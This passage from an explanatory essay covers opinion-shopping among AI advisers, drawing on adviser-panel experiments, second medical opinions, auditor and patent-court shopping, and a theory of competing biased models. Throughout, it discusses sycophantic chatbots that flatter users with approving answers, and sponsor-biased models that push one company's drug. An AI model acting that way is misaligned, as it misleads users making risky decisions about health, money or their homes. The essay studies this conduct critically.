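Sycophantic models that tell the restaurant owner what she hopes to hear may create the same problem. The experiment used selected human estimates, not flattering chatbots, but it suggests that she may be encouraged by sycophantic answers even if she knows about sycophancy.

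### Panels of one, three and five AI advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran judge-advisor experiments in Japanese with 348 online workers. In the main experiment, 260 of them each made 50 predictions with the help of one, three or five AI advisers. Each participant had one of three tasks:

- **Income:** whether a person in 1990s US census data earned more than $50,000 a year.
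- **Recidivism:** whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years.
- **Dating:** whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again.

The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction through a series of tests on the data, rather than chatbots. Each was right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%). GPT-4o turned the main factors behind each prediction into a short written explanation. Participants saw the advisers one after another and had to identify the factors each had used, so they couldn't easily skip an adviser.

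Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time on average. In the income task, final answers were right 73.7% of the time with three advisers and 70.6% with one. In the dating task, the median participant scored 68% with three advisers and 64% with one. Panel size made no significant difference to accuracy in the recidivism task. Accuracy with five advisers was not significantly higher than with one in any task, although the difference was close to significant in the dating task.

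Participants left much of the advice unused. A participant who always followed a single adviser would have scored 70%, more than the median participant in the dating task scored with three. If the advisers' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. The real figures were probably lower, because all the trees learned from the same 500 cases.

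Tsuchiya and Baba think near-even splits explain why five advisers were no better. When the five split four to one, participants' final answers were more accurate than their first answers in all three tasks. When they split three to two, accuracy did not change significantly in any task, and some participants described conflicting advice as confusing.

### What one dissenting adviser changes

The clearest evidence that a single dissenter can protect people comes from the panels of three advisers. In the income task, participants who started with the correct answer kept it in only 21% of cases when all three advisers were wrong, but in 60% when one adviser dissented from the wrong majority.

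But dissent also made people reject good advice. Participants who had started with the wrong answer switched in 90% of cases when all three advisers gave the right one, and in 46% when only two did. The other tasks showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

When a question has only two possible answers and most advisers contradict the participant, an adviser who dissents from the majority must agree with the participant. The participant then has an ally, whether right or wrong. If the restaurant owner's plan is bad, she resembles the participants who started with the wrong answer. Those participants nearly always gave up their answer when every adviser contradicted them, so she might have dropped her plan if none of the three models had approved it. The third model's approval gave her an ally, and participants with an ally kept their wrong answer more than half the time.

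Overall, dissent reduced conformity without reliably raising accuracy. When a participant's first answer differed from the majority's, the final answer in the income task was right 57% of the time after unanimous advice and 51% after split advice, compared with 53% and 47% in the recidivism task and 57% and 48% in the dating task. Tsuchiya and Baba report in their text that none of these differences was significant, but their table marks the income difference as significant.

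If people always responded at the rates in the income figures, a dissenter would improve accuracy only if the majority was wrong in more than 53% of the cases where it contradicted the user. A panel wrong that often would be useless anyway, unless the user was asking about something she already knew well.

This calculation assumes that the dissenter caused the difference, but the experiment can't establish that because Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign dissent randomly. Dissent occurred wherever the decision trees disagreed, and those cases may have been harder. In the income task, participants were less confident about these cases before they saw any advice, at 3.5 against 3.9 on a scale from 0 to 6. Harder cases would lower accuracy with or without a dissenter. Difficulty is a less obvious explanation for people keeping their first answers, since someone who is unsure should be more willing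 to switch. Showing the same cases with and without a dissenter could separate the effect of dissent from that of difficulty.

It is also unclear how much of the response to unanimous panels was due to conformity pressure, the pull towards a view because the majority holds it. One participant wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring", and another described changing an answer by majority vote. On average, participants reported little pressure, between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Tsuchiya and Baba tested 18 correlations between switching and either felt pressure or the AI's perceived intelligence, and only 3 were statistically significant.

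In a second experiment, 88 people received advice from panels of three AI advisers with human faces, names and a chatty tone. These human features did not significantly change accuracy or how much people relied on the advice. Most participants probably followed unanimous panels because they assumed that three matching answers were likely to be right. That assumption is less safe when advisers share mistakes.

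### When a second opinion contradicts an AI

An earlier study tested a simpler conflict, between one AI model and one other person. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked 428 people to judge whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI model's answer, which was right for 15 of the reviews, and three of the four groups also saw another person's answer. Participants did not answer before seeing this advice, so the researchers could measure only how often participants agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong.

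The second opinions made people agree with the AI less in both situations. When the opinions came from workers who usually agreed with the AI, participants accepted its wrong answers 12 percentage points less often but rejected its right answers 6 points more often. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the benefit and the harm roughly cancelled, and accuracy did not change significantly. At those rates, a second opinion would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a third of the time.

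People seem to have reacted to the disagreement itself without working out who was right. When one of these workers contradicted the AI, participants' odds of following the AI fell by about 70%, whether the AI was right or wrong.

The quality of the second opinion made surprisingly little difference. The agreement rates that Lu and colleagues report imply that the workers who usually agreed with the AI were right about 72% of the time, and the other two groups about 52% and 42%, no better than a coin toss. The opinions of these two less accurate groups still reduced people's reliance on the AI, and those of the least accurate group reduced it most.

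One reason may be that participants rushed. Half of them finished the experiment in under three minutes, which is less than nine seconds for each review of nearly 300 words. They can't have read the reviews properly, so they had little except the advice to go on. The experiment is better evidence about people who use advice as a shortcut than about someone deciding whether to risk her house.

In a second experiment with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI model, although it still came from the workers. The label had no significant effect on how people used the advice. This suggests that people would react similarly to disagreement between two AI models, but real models would make different mistakes than the workers did.

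A third experiment, with 336 people, gave a more hopeful result. Participants with access to second opinions saw one only if they asked, and just over a third ever did. Lu and colleagues looked at the 31 people who had asked at least once and whose second opinions came from workers who usually agreed with the AI. These people accepted the AI's wrong answers 47% of the time, compared with 61% for similar people who had no second opinions, and did not reject significantly more of its right answers.

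This is the best evidence in the three experiments that a second opinion can help people distinguish good advice from bad, but it is still thin. The group was small (31 people) and had chosen to ask, and its gain in accuracy, from 69% to 73%, was not statistically significant. They also asked only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (51% of the time) than when it was right (47%), so they had little idea when they needed help.

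### When an AI's own evidence conflicts

Disagreement can also arise within a single AI system. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car from the photographs alone, the specifications alone, and both together. All participants saw the combined assessment, and half also saw the other two.

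The researchers selected the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the partial verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the verdict was right, but participants treated it as evidence. When the partial verdicts agreed, showing them made participants more likely to follow a correct combined verdict (80.0%, up from 70.8%) and less likely to reject a wrong one (25.0%, down from 37.5%).

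Accuracy on these cars rose by 3.8 points, but only because the AI was usually right. If it had been right less than about 58% of the time, the same changes would have made people less accurate.

Showing people that the partial verdicts disagreed barely changed how often they followed the combined verdict. They followed a correct combined verdict 69.4% of the time when they could see the conflict and 68.8% when they couldn't. They rejected a wrong one 46.7% of the time when they could see the conflict and 46.2% when they couldn't.

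Ignoring the conflict was the right response in this experiment because the researchers had made it uninformative. Participants could not have known this, and they got no feedback that would have taught them. In a real product, conflicting evidence may well be a sign of error. The experiment suggests that people will not necessarily treat it as a warning unless prompted.

Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found that visible disagreement clearly reduced reliance on the AI. This may be because the second opinion in their study contradicted the AI's final answer. In the car experiment, the combined verdict always matched one of the partial verdicts, so participants may have assumed that the AI had already dealt with the conflict.

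The table shows how disagreement or agreement changed people's use of advice in each experiment. Tsuchiya and Baba's percentages cover only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

| Experiment | What changed | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsuchiya and Baba, income | Three agree → one dissents | 90% → 46% | 21% → 60% |
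| Tsuchiya and Baba, recidivism | Three agree → one dissents | 54% → 31% | 42% → 75% |
| Tsuchiya and Baba, dating | Three agree → one dissents | 59% → 37% | 32% → 65% |
| Lu and colleagues, first experiment | AI alone → second opinion from a worker who usually agrees with it | Down 6 points | Up 12 points |
| Mishra and colleagues, conflicting evidence | Conflict hidden → shown | 68.8% → 69.4% | 46.2% → 46.7% |
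| Mishra and colleagues, matching evidence | Agreement hidden → shown | 70.8% → 80.0% | 37.5% → 25.0% |

An aid that helped people tell right advice from wrong would raise both percentages in a table row. In every row where the display clearly changed behaviour, one percentage rose and the other fell, because people became either more willing or less willing to follow any advice, right or wrong.

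### What a user needs to settle a disagreement

Noticing a disagreement can make people less willing to follow an AI model or the majority of a panel. Whether that helps them depends on what they rely on instead. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had only their own first answers, which were less accurate than any single adviser. Someone with expertise would lose less by ignoring the panel. The restaurant owner would be relying on a plan that she badly wants to be good.

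The experiments may underestimate the value of disagreement, because participants had to answer on the spot. None measured whether disagreement would make people delay a decision or check it elsewhere. Lu and colleagues' participants did spend longer on each review when the second opinions often contradicted the AI, which is a small sign that disagreement might have this effect.

To check conflicting verdicts, people need information that the verdicts don't contain. Lu and colleagues suggest giving users the reasons for each opinion and telling them when each adviser tends to be wrong. Mishra and colleagues recommend stating how reliable the advice is when its evidence conflicts, and explaining the conflict. In their experiment, one explanation covered the photographs and another covered the specifications, but neither explained why the two pointed to different conclusions.

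Explanations alone may not be enough for people to tell which adviser is wrong. In the car experiment, explanations led people to follow correct advice more often but didn't help them spot wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues point out that an AI's explanation of its verdict is not further evidence about the car. A mechanic's inspection would be, because it could show that one of the verdicts was wrong.

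The restaurant owner can look for where her three answers diverge. The first two models may have assumed that she would make the repayments from her present income, while the third assumed that the new branch would make a profit within six months. In that case the models disagree about the forecast, and she can compare it with the accounts of her first branch, which still loses money. If they differ over something nobody can check yet, such as how many customers a new street will bring, she can't find out which is right before she signs. She can still work out whether she would keep her house if the two that said no are right.

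## Second opinions and opinion-shopping in medicine, auditing and the courts

Patients, company managers and litigants also choose between advisers or judges, and some choose whoever seems most likely to give them what they want. Because these choices affect other people, hospitals, regulators and courts have tried to control them. The records of these efforts also include later outcomes, such as whether a company went bankrupt or a patient turned out to have cancer, which the experiments with AI advisers left out.

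### How often a second doctor disagrees

Second medical opinions often differ from the first, but the rate depends on the illness and on what researchers count as a difference. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviews 33 studies of second opinions that patients sought themselves. In two of the studies, the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis for 50% and 57% of patients and changed it for 13% and 15%. Treatment advice can change more often than the diagnosis. Among lung cancer patients, second doctors disagreed with the diagnosis in 9% of cases and with the treatment in 37%. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) cites a review of cancer studies in which second opinions changed the diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in 12% to 69% of cases.

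In their summary, Greenfield and colleagues write that disagreement could have had a major effect on the patient in up to 58% of cases. That figure is the share of disagreements in the lung cancer study that were that serious (53 of 91). Jahanzeb gives the share of all 188 patients in the study, which is 28%.

Patients most often ask a second doctor to confirm or refute what the first one told them. At one neurology clinic, 59% of patients who came for a second opinion hoped for a different diagnosis or treatment. At an eye hospital, 41% came because their first doctor had said that no treatment was possible or that the outlook was poor. Hoping for better news isn't answer-shopping as long as the patient still weighs the bad news.

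Patients' hope for a different answer doesn't necessarily change the second opinion. Jahanzeb describes a Dutch study of 70 patients with advanced cancer, 66% of whom expected the second opinion to differ from the first. Afterwards, 56% described the two as largely consistent and another 33% as completely consistent. The agreement made patients less uncertain, but no less anxious. A sycophantic AI adviser that detected the same hope might have given more of them the answer they wanted.

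In an Israeli survey that Greenfield and colleagues cite, 91% of people who had obtained a second medical opinion preferred it to the first. In another study, 39% said the second doctor listened more and 41% said the second doctor was friendlier. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose the sycophantic chatbot for similar reasons, but these reasons don't show whose advice was better in either case.

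### Why a changed opinion may not be a better one

One of the highest rates of disagreement comes from Medexo, a German company that provides second opinions. *Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany* (Weyerstraß, Prediger and colleagues, 2020) analysed its records for 1,414 patients, most of whom had joint or back problems. Medexo's specialists read each patient's scans and medical documents but did not meet the patient. For the 1,281 patients whose records allowed a comparison, the specialists did not confirm 830 of the original recommendations, or 65%. The rate was 82% for shoulders, 74% for knees and 68% for spines.

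Earlier studies found that first and second doctors agreed on 59–86% of knee cases, compared with only 26% at Medexo. Patients who already doubted their doctor's advice may have been more likely to use Medexo, and doctors who examine a patient may judge differently from specialists who see only the documents. The disagreement therefore does not show that two-thirds of the first doctors were wrong.

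Even a reliable figure for how often doctors disagree doesn't show which doctor was right. Suppose two doctors each give the right answer on whether to operate for 80% of patients, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 32% of patients, and each will be right in about half of those cases. A patient who always follows the second doctor will do no better than one who always follows the first.

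Medexo's follow-up surveys are little help in deciding between them. Of the 221 patients who reported their choice of treatment, about 60% had followed the second opinion. Weyerstraß and colleagues found that these patients were no more satisfied with the result than the rest. This is weak evidence against the second opinions, because the sample is small and the patients who rejected the advice may have had different problems. Of those asked, 40% had consulted yet another doctor, so many patients apparently did not treat the second opinion as final.

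The direction of the change varies too. Ferreira, Zadro and colleagues (2022), in *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, found that second opinions typically recommended fewer operations than first ones. Among prostate cancer patients in a study that Jahanzeb cites, 71% of first opinions and 91% of second opinions favoured surgery, and the increase included patients with low-risk disease. These changes could all be corrections only if first doctors recommend spinal surgery too often and prostate surgery too rarely, which is possible, but the changes alone can't prove it.

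Evidence from outside the two opinions can show which is better. In a German study of 164 patients with breast or gynaecological cancers, 35% of the first consultations did not comply with medical guidelines, and second opinions improved the care of 57% of the patients. Guidelines are a better standard than one more doctor's view, although following them doesn't guarantee that a patient lives longer. An American study of breast imaging could compare the reviews with later cancer diagnoses, which are a firmer standard. The first review had missed 35% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed after a second review of the images. Finding those cancers was a clear benefit, but a full account would also count the healthy patients whom the second review alarmed.

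### Independent reviewers and an arbiter

A second doctor who knows the first doctor's answer may not give an independent one. Weyerstraß and colleagues cite a study in which orthopaedic surgeons recommended an intervention more often when they knew that the first doctor had. In another study, about two-thirds of 65 oncologists thought such knowledge was likely to influence second opinions. Some doctors also deliberately hide disagreement. Jahanzeb describes interviews with 26 Dutch cancer specialists in which doctors said they avoided reporting minor differences to protect their relationship with the referring doctor.

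AI models have no colleagues to offend, but a user who pastes one model's answer into another also reveals the first opinion. If the second model then agrees, the user can't tell whether it would have given the same answer without seeing the first.

Ferreira and colleagues describe a more structured process at a large private hospital in Brazil for patients whose doctors had recommended spinal surgery. Each patient saw two specialists who did not perform spinal operations, an orthopaedic surgeon and a physiatrist (a doctor who specialises in rehabilitation). The two made their recommendations independently. If both advised against surgery, the hospital offered physiotherapy. If they disagreed, or both favoured surgery, a board of senior surgeons made the final recommendation.

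This process prevents answer-shopping because the patient doesn't choose the reviewers or decide when to stop asking. It also treats two refusals as final, but not two approvals.

Suppose the two specialists and the board each make independent mistakes at the rates in the earlier worked example, 20% in either direction. An unnecessary operation reaches the board unless both specialists refuse it, which they do 64% of the time. The board approves 20% of the remaining 36%, so 7.2% of unnecessary operations go ahead. But the process also blocks 23.2% of necessary operations, because both specialists mistakenly refuse 4% and the board stops another 19.2%.

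Another Brazilian study in the review used simpler arbitration, in which a third surgeon gave an opinion only if the first two completely disagreed. With the same error rates, this gives the same result as a majority of three, so it lets through 10.4% of unnecessary operations and blocks 10.4% of necessary ones. It needs the third surgeon for only 32% of patients. The hospital's stricter process makes sense if an unnecessary spinal operation does much more harm than a delay.

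The hospital's reviewers, like Medexo's, did not confirm about two-thirds of the original recommendations. An arbiter can settle what to do next and still be wrong, and it is uncertain whether patients fared better as a result of these reviews. Ferreira and colleagues found 12 studies, none of them a randomised trial and 11 of them of poor quality. They concluded that second opinions may reduce the number of operations at first, but that some patients may only be delaying surgery.

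### Companies that shop for an auditor

In auditing, researchers can check advice against a clearer outcome, bankruptcy. An auditor examines a company's accounts on behalf of investors and others who rely on them. An auditor who seriously doubts that the company can stay in business in the near future includes a "going concern" warning in the audit report. A warning can lower the company's share price and credit rating and make it harder to raise money, so managers have a strong reason to look for an auditor who won't give one.

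Researchers at first found it hard to show that this search succeeds, because early studies found that companies that changed auditors were no more likely to receive a clean opinion afterwards. But that comparison can miss successful shopping. Suppose a struggling company has a 60% chance of a warning if it keeps its auditor and 45% if it changes. If it changes and still receives the warning, its record shows only a change of auditor followed by a bad result, even though the change improved its odds.

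In 2000 the accounting scholar Clive Lennox proposed a better test, which *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* (DeFond, Zhang and Zhao, 2018) summarises. Lennox used data on British companies to predict each company's chance of an unfavourable opinion if it kept its auditor and if it switched. The difference between the two predictions explained what companies did, which suggests that they tended to make the choice that lowered their risk. By this test, a company can shop without changing auditors, if it stays because a new auditor would probably be stricter. A chatbot user does much the same by returning to the one model that usually gives approving answers.

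The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) describes an American study by Jong-Hag Choi and three colleagues. They examined about 3,560 companies that had reported a loss or were spending more cash than their business brought in. They estimated that 57% of the companies shopped for an opinion. Auditors gave going concern warnings to 16% of the shoppers and 28% of the others.

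Part of that gap may come from the method, because Choi and colleagues counted a company as shopping when it made the choice that usually reduces the chance of a warning. The 142 companies that filed for bankruptcy are a better test, because a warning would have been justified for all of them. Among these, 45% of the shoppers and 19% of the others had received clean opinions, so their investors had no warning.

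Shoppers also misstated their accounts more often than companies that did not shop, but only if they changed auditors. Choi and colleagues suggest that a new auditor has spent money getting to know the client and doesn't want to lose the client before recovering that cost. Audit firms that accepted many such clients tended to be smaller, with less reputation to protect, and their work for other clients was also poorer.

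DeFond and colleagues looked for opinion-shopping in companies' accounts. Accounts depend on estimates, such as how long a machine will last. If managers assume a longer life, they can spread the machine's cost over more years and report a higher profit now. DeFond and colleagues collected changes to such estimates from 1,528 American companies that switched auditors between 2004 and 2015. Managers chose to make changes that raised profits in about 2% of company-years before a switch and 4.5% afterwards. Changes that lowered profits, or that outside events forced on the company, did not become more common.

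The companies that made these discretionary changes after switching were more likely to later correct their profits downwards, so many of the new estimates were probably too optimistic. But DeFond and colleagues could not tell whether the new auditors knew this when they accepted the estimates. A new auditor knows less about the company than the old one did, so managers may have misled it.

The restaurant owner's third model could have made the same mistake without being sycophantic. In a new chat, it would have had her plan but not the other models' objections. If she left out that the first restaurant loses money, the model could have honestly approved the plan based on the facts it had.

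### Shopping for fewer false alarms

Some companies that avoid a warning did not deserve one. Chen, Francis and Hou (2017), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, studied American companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm. These companies also succeeded in avoiding going concern warnings, but the successful ones were more often at low risk of bankruptcy and tended to choose offices that rarely gave false warnings. Their later accounts were also of higher quality than those of companies that shopped without success. Chen and colleagues conclude that this kind of shopping mostly improved audits.

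The result doesn't contradict Choi and colleagues' findings, because the two studies covered different moves by different companies. A healthy company that leaves an overcautious audit office and a failing company that finds a lenient auditor both replace a likely warning with a clean opinion. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by later bankruptcies, but not from the opinion itself.

A user whose AI adviser has refused a plan faces the same problem. Suppose the first model approves 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. A more accurate model approves 95% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, so it is almost 5 times as likely to approve a good plan as a bad one. A lenient model approves 95% of good plans and 60% of bad ones, so it is only about 1.6 times as likely to approve a good plan as a bad one. Both would probably approve a good plan that the first had refused, and a user who judges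 them by how often they approve plans could easily prefer the lenient one.

To tell them apart, the user needs to know how often each model has been wrong in each direction. Audit offices have such a record because every year some companies they warned survive and some they cleared go bankrupt. The restaurant owner had no such record for any of her three models.

### Courts that compete for plaintiffs

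Litigants can sometimes choose between courts, which lawyers call forum shopping. Klerman and Reilly (2016), in *Forum Selling*, explain that the plaintiff usually chooses the court, so a judge who wants more cases can attract them by making the procedure more favourable to plaintiffs. They call this "forum selling". Most judges have no wish to do this, but if plaintiffs can sue anywhere, a few judges can attract a large share of a country's cases.

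Until 2017, the owner of an American patent could sue most large companies in almost any federal court. Many owners chose the Eastern District of Texas, a mostly rural area with no major city or technology industry. Its share of patent cases rose from 13% in 2007 to 44% in the first half of 2015. Gugliuzza and Anderson, in *Why Do Judges Compete for Cases?*, note that a single judge heard most of these cases in Marshall, a town of 23,000 people.

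The district's judges were reluctant to grant summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the judge finds no real dispute about the facts. This was an important attraction for plaintiffs, and it required no change to patent law. Defendants request most summary judgments and patent owners win most trials, so refusing summary judgment generally helps the owners. Summary judgment ended 0.8% of patent cases in the district, compared with 3.7% elsewhere. Owners also won 72% of jury trials there, compared with 61% nationally. Since most cases settle, the prospect of a trial before such a jury strengthened plaintiffs' position in negotiations.

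Plaintiffs could also choose their judge. Most federal courts assign cases randomly among a district's judges, but in East Texas a plaintiff selected a town from a menu in the filing system. The court published how it divided each town's cases between the judges. Higher courts rarely review procedural decisions, so they could do little about such practices.

Klerman and Reilly think the judges probably wanted prestige and more business for the local economy. They point out that for a time the district required parties to ask permission before requesting summary judgment in patent cases but not in others, which a general belief in jury trials would not explain.

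Competition between courts need not favour one side. When two companies sign a contract, they often agree which court will settle any future dispute. Neither knows yet who will sue, so both have a reason to want a fair and efficient court. Klerman and Reilly cite New York, which attracted such contracts by creating a commercial division with expert judges. The harm arises when one side chooses the court alone, after the dispute has begun.

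Disputes over internet addresses are a simpler example. A trademark owner who claims that someone else's web address infringes the trademark chooses the organisation that will appoint the arbitrator. In the system's early years, the two organisations where trademark owners won more often came to dominate the market, and a third, where they won less often, closed in less than two years. In mid-2001, one of the two leaders issued eleven press releases, ten of them about victories for trademark owners. Jay Kesan and Andres Gallo later used a statistical analysis to attribute the leaders' success to efficiency, not bias. Klerman and Reilly find that conclusion hard to reconcile with the earlier figures but call for further analysis.

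### What happened when courts restricted the choice

American courts have tried two remedies for forum shopping in patent cases. One was a 2017 Supreme Court ruling that narrowed the choice of court. A patent owner could sue an American company only in the state where it was incorporated, or in a district where it had committed infringement and had a regular place of business. Few large technology companies met either condition in East Texas, and Apple closed its two shops there to avoid meeting the second.

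Managing IP's *Half-year data reveals how far Eastern District of Texas has fallen* (2018) reports that East Texas's share of new patent cases had fallen to 11.8% in the first half of 2018. But that year Alan Albright, a former patent litigator, became a judge in Waco, in the Western District of Texas, and publicly invited patent owners to sue there. The district also includes Austin, where most large technology companies have offices. Waco had received five patent cases in the two years before his appointment and received more than 2,000 in his first three years, nearly a quarter of the national total.

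The second remedy was random assignment. In July 2022 the Western District's chief judge ordered that Waco's new patent cases be divided at random among twelve judges. Gugliuzza and Anderson point out that many cases still went to Albright because they were related to ones he had already handled. Even so, the law firm Farella Braun + Martel says in *EDTX's Resurgence as the Top Patent Hot Spot* that the order effectively ended Waco's popularity.

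Plaintiffs then returned to East Texas, where they could still largely choose their judge. The Texas Lawbook (2025) reports that patent filings there grew from 470 in 2022 to 1,069 in 2024. It quotes an analyst at the legal data company Lex Machina, who attributes the increase to plaintiffs no longer being sure that Albright would hear their cases. Speed and the eastern judges' long experience of patent trials may also have attracted plaintiffs. According to Global Legal Post's *US district court patent filings hit 10-year high in 2025* (2026), East Texas received 1,245 of the 4,547 patent cases filed in 2025, more than twice as many as West Texas.

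| Period | East Texas's share of US patent cases | Restriction in force |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 13% | None |
| 2014 | 28% | None |
| First half of 2015 | 44% | None |
| First half of 2018 | 12% | Narrower choice of court |
| 2024 | About 20% | Narrower choice, plus random assignment in Waco |
| 2025 | 27% | Narrower choice, plus random assignment in Waco |

Both remedies worked where they applied, but plaintiffs found another way to reach a favourable judge. Klerman and Reilly had predicted that random assignment within a district would achieve little, since a small district may have several judges who favour plaintiffs. They preferred to narrow the choice of district. Waco shows that this can also fail if the remaining choices include even one judge whom plaintiffs favour. Gugliuzza and Anderson therefore recommend a federal law requiring every district to assign all cases randomly among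 several judges, so that plaintiffs would have no predictable court to move to.

### What companies must disclose about their auditors

Audit regulators mostly rely on disclosure rather than limiting companies' choice of auditor. When an American company changes auditors, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, requires a public notice within five business days. The company must report any disagreement with the old auditor, and any unfavourable opinion, from the previous two years. The SEC also requests a letter from the old auditor stating whether it agrees with the company's account, which gives the auditor a chance to correct a misleading one.

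The company must also report whether it consulted the new auditor beforehand, but DeFond and colleagues doubt that this rule is as effective. The managers and the new auditor have reasons to conceal such a conversation, and no third party can easily contradict them. Managers can also avoid the conversation by studying which accounting choices an auditor has allowed other clients to make.

Disclosure gives investors useful clues. In DeFond and colleagues' data, discretionary changes that raised profits were more common when the company had reported a disagreement with its old auditor, and when it had switched in the last quarter of its financial year. But disclosure rules evidently did not stop companies from shopping. Choi and colleagues found that shopping fell sharply in 2004–2006, after Congress created a national body to oversee auditors, and then returned to its earlier level.

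### Remedies for a user with no opponent

The remedies act on different parts of the process, so they fail in different ways.

| Remedy | What it acts on | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing earlier opinions | What other people know | Notice of a change of auditor | Nobody may know about an unreported consultation |
| Consulting the previous adviser | Whether its objections still count | The old auditor's letter | The decision-maker can ignore the objections |
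| Random assignment | Who gives the opinion | The Waco order | People can move to a court without it |
| Arbitration | Who settles a disagreement | The Brazilian surgical board | The arbiter may be wrong |

All four remedies depend on someone other than the person who wants a particular answer. Investors read the notices, a court assigns the judge, and a hospital convenes the board. A private chatbot user has no opposing party to complain and no duty to tell anyone what the other models advised. She would have to impose any remedy on herself, and could drop it as soon as she got an answer she didn't like.

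Consulting the previous adviser is the easiest remedy to copy, because it takes only a few minutes and requires no other person. After the third model approved her plan, the restaurant owner could have pasted in the first two models' objections and asked it to answer each one with figures. She could then have shown those answers to the first two. Brooks did something similar when he passed replies between ChatGPT and Gemini. The objections need to come after the model's own opinion, because a model that sees them first can no longer give an independent one. A sycophantic model might still dismiss the objections, but the owner would at least have to read its reasons.

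Arbitration also works with AI advisers, provided the user chooses the arbiter before she sees the answers. Picking another chatbot afterwards would only give her one more opinion to shop among. She could instead decide at the outset that an accountant will settle any disagreement. The cost may be modest, since two independent models with the error rates in the worked example would disagree about only 32% of plans. But AI models share many mistakes, and the accountant would never see a plan that both wrongly approve.

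The Brazilian hospital's stricter rule deals with that problem. A user considering a loan against her house could ask two models, drop the plan if both refuse, and otherwise take it to an accountant. Under this rule, the restaurant owner would have stopped after the second refusal. She might have lost a good opportunity, but she would not have risked her house.

Random assignment works poorly for AI advisers. A user who rolls a die to decide which model to ask can't choose the most lenient one, but she can still go to another chatbot if she dislikes the answer, just as plaintiffs who could no longer choose their judge in Waco could still file in East Texas. Bankruptcy law offers a more practical idea. Klerman and Reilly report that some scholars suggest companies should name the court that would handle their bankruptcy while they are still healthy, when they have more reason to choose a good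 one. A user could likewise choose her panel of AI advisers before she has a plan to defend.

Disclosure can help when the decision affects somebody else. If the restaurant owner shares her house with a husband, he has as much to lose as she does, and can ask to see every answer before he agrees to the loan. Like the SEC, he would depend on being told about all the advisers consulted. Unlike an investor, who can't order a new audit, he could show the plan to the same three models himself, in neutral words and with the first restaurant's accounts attached.

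## What competition for users does to the advisers

The judges in East Texas attracted patent cases by making their courts more favourable to plaintiffs, who could choose where to sue. AI companies also compete to be chosen, and a user who dislikes a chatbot can leave it within seconds. Companies use people's choices and ratings to train later models, so the restaurant owner's preference for the third model, along with millions of similar choices, can change the advice other people get. That advice may become more accurate or more agreeable, depending on what users reward.

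### How biased advisers could produce good advice

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) presents the most optimistic theory. It proves that, under certain conditions, competition between biased models can serve a user nearly as well as a perfectly aligned model, one whose only aim is to serve her interests.

In one example, a doctor consults several AI models about treatment. Each model is made or sponsored by a drug company, so it favours that company's drug as well as good treatment. None of the models is aligned with the doctor, but their biases differ and can cancel out.

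The exact condition uses utility functions, which give a score to each action in each situation. Let u(a, y) be the user's score for taking action a when the facts are y, and let U₁ to Uₖ be the scores of the k companies behind the models. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every set of facts:

| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

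The set of all such weighted averages is the convex hull of the companies' utilities. Some mixture of what the companies want must match what the user wants to within ε. The constant doesn't affect which action is best, because it adds the same amount to every score.

Suppose there are two drugs, A and B, each right for half of the patients. The doctor scores 1 for prescribing the right drug and 0 for the wrong one. Each company gets the doctor's score, plus 1.5 when she prescribes its drug. The average of the two companies' scores is the doctor's score plus 0.75, whichever drug she prescribes. With c = −0.75, the condition holds exactly (ε = 0), even though each company wants her to prescribe its drug to every patient.

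### Three results about competing advisers

Collina and colleagues prove three results about Nash equilibria, in which no company can do better by changing only its own model. All three require the convex hull condition.

In the first case, the user talks to every model and makes the best possible use of their answers. If she could learn the best action from a perfectly aligned model, she ends up at most 2ε worse off than she would with that model.

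The second covers a less calculating user. As the conversation goes on, she honestly tells each model how good every option looks to her, and at the end she usually picks the option that looks best. She still does nearly as well as possible if her information and the models' information largely substitute for each other.

In the third result, the user instead tests all the models, picks the one that would give her the best outcomes on average, and relies on it alone for every case. She then does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model. This result requires no further assumptions about what each party knows.

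The two drug companies show why. Suppose the doctor relies on company A's model, which recommends drug A to everyone, so half of her patients get the right drug. Company A scores 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, more than the 1.75 it would score if every patient got the right drug. Company B scores only 0.5 but would also score 1.75 if every patient got the right drug, so it gains by offering an honest model. The doctor switches to it because her patients do better. A cannot win her back with a biased model, since no model gives better results than an honest one. If B instead started with a model only slightly better than A's, A would gain by improving on it, and the two would keep outdoing each other until the advice was honest.

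The general proof has the same structure. Suppose the user were more than 2ε worse off than with an aligned model. Any company could then win her by offering one. If none does, every company must score the present outcome at least as high as the outcome of aligned advice, and the same holds for any weighted average of their scores. One such average matches the user's own scores to within ε. Comparing two outcomes can double that error, so she can be at most 2ε worse off, which contradicts the assumption.

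### What the guarantee requires of the user

The doctor in the example knows how her patients would fare with each model, but learning this takes many cases. The model from the earlier examples approves 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, while the lenient model approves 95% of good plans and 60% of bad ones. If half of all plans are good, the first model judges 80% of plans correctly and the lenient one 67.5%. Someone would have to test each model on about 100 plans with known outcomes before the expected gap was twice its standard error, the usual minimum for telling a real difference from chance.

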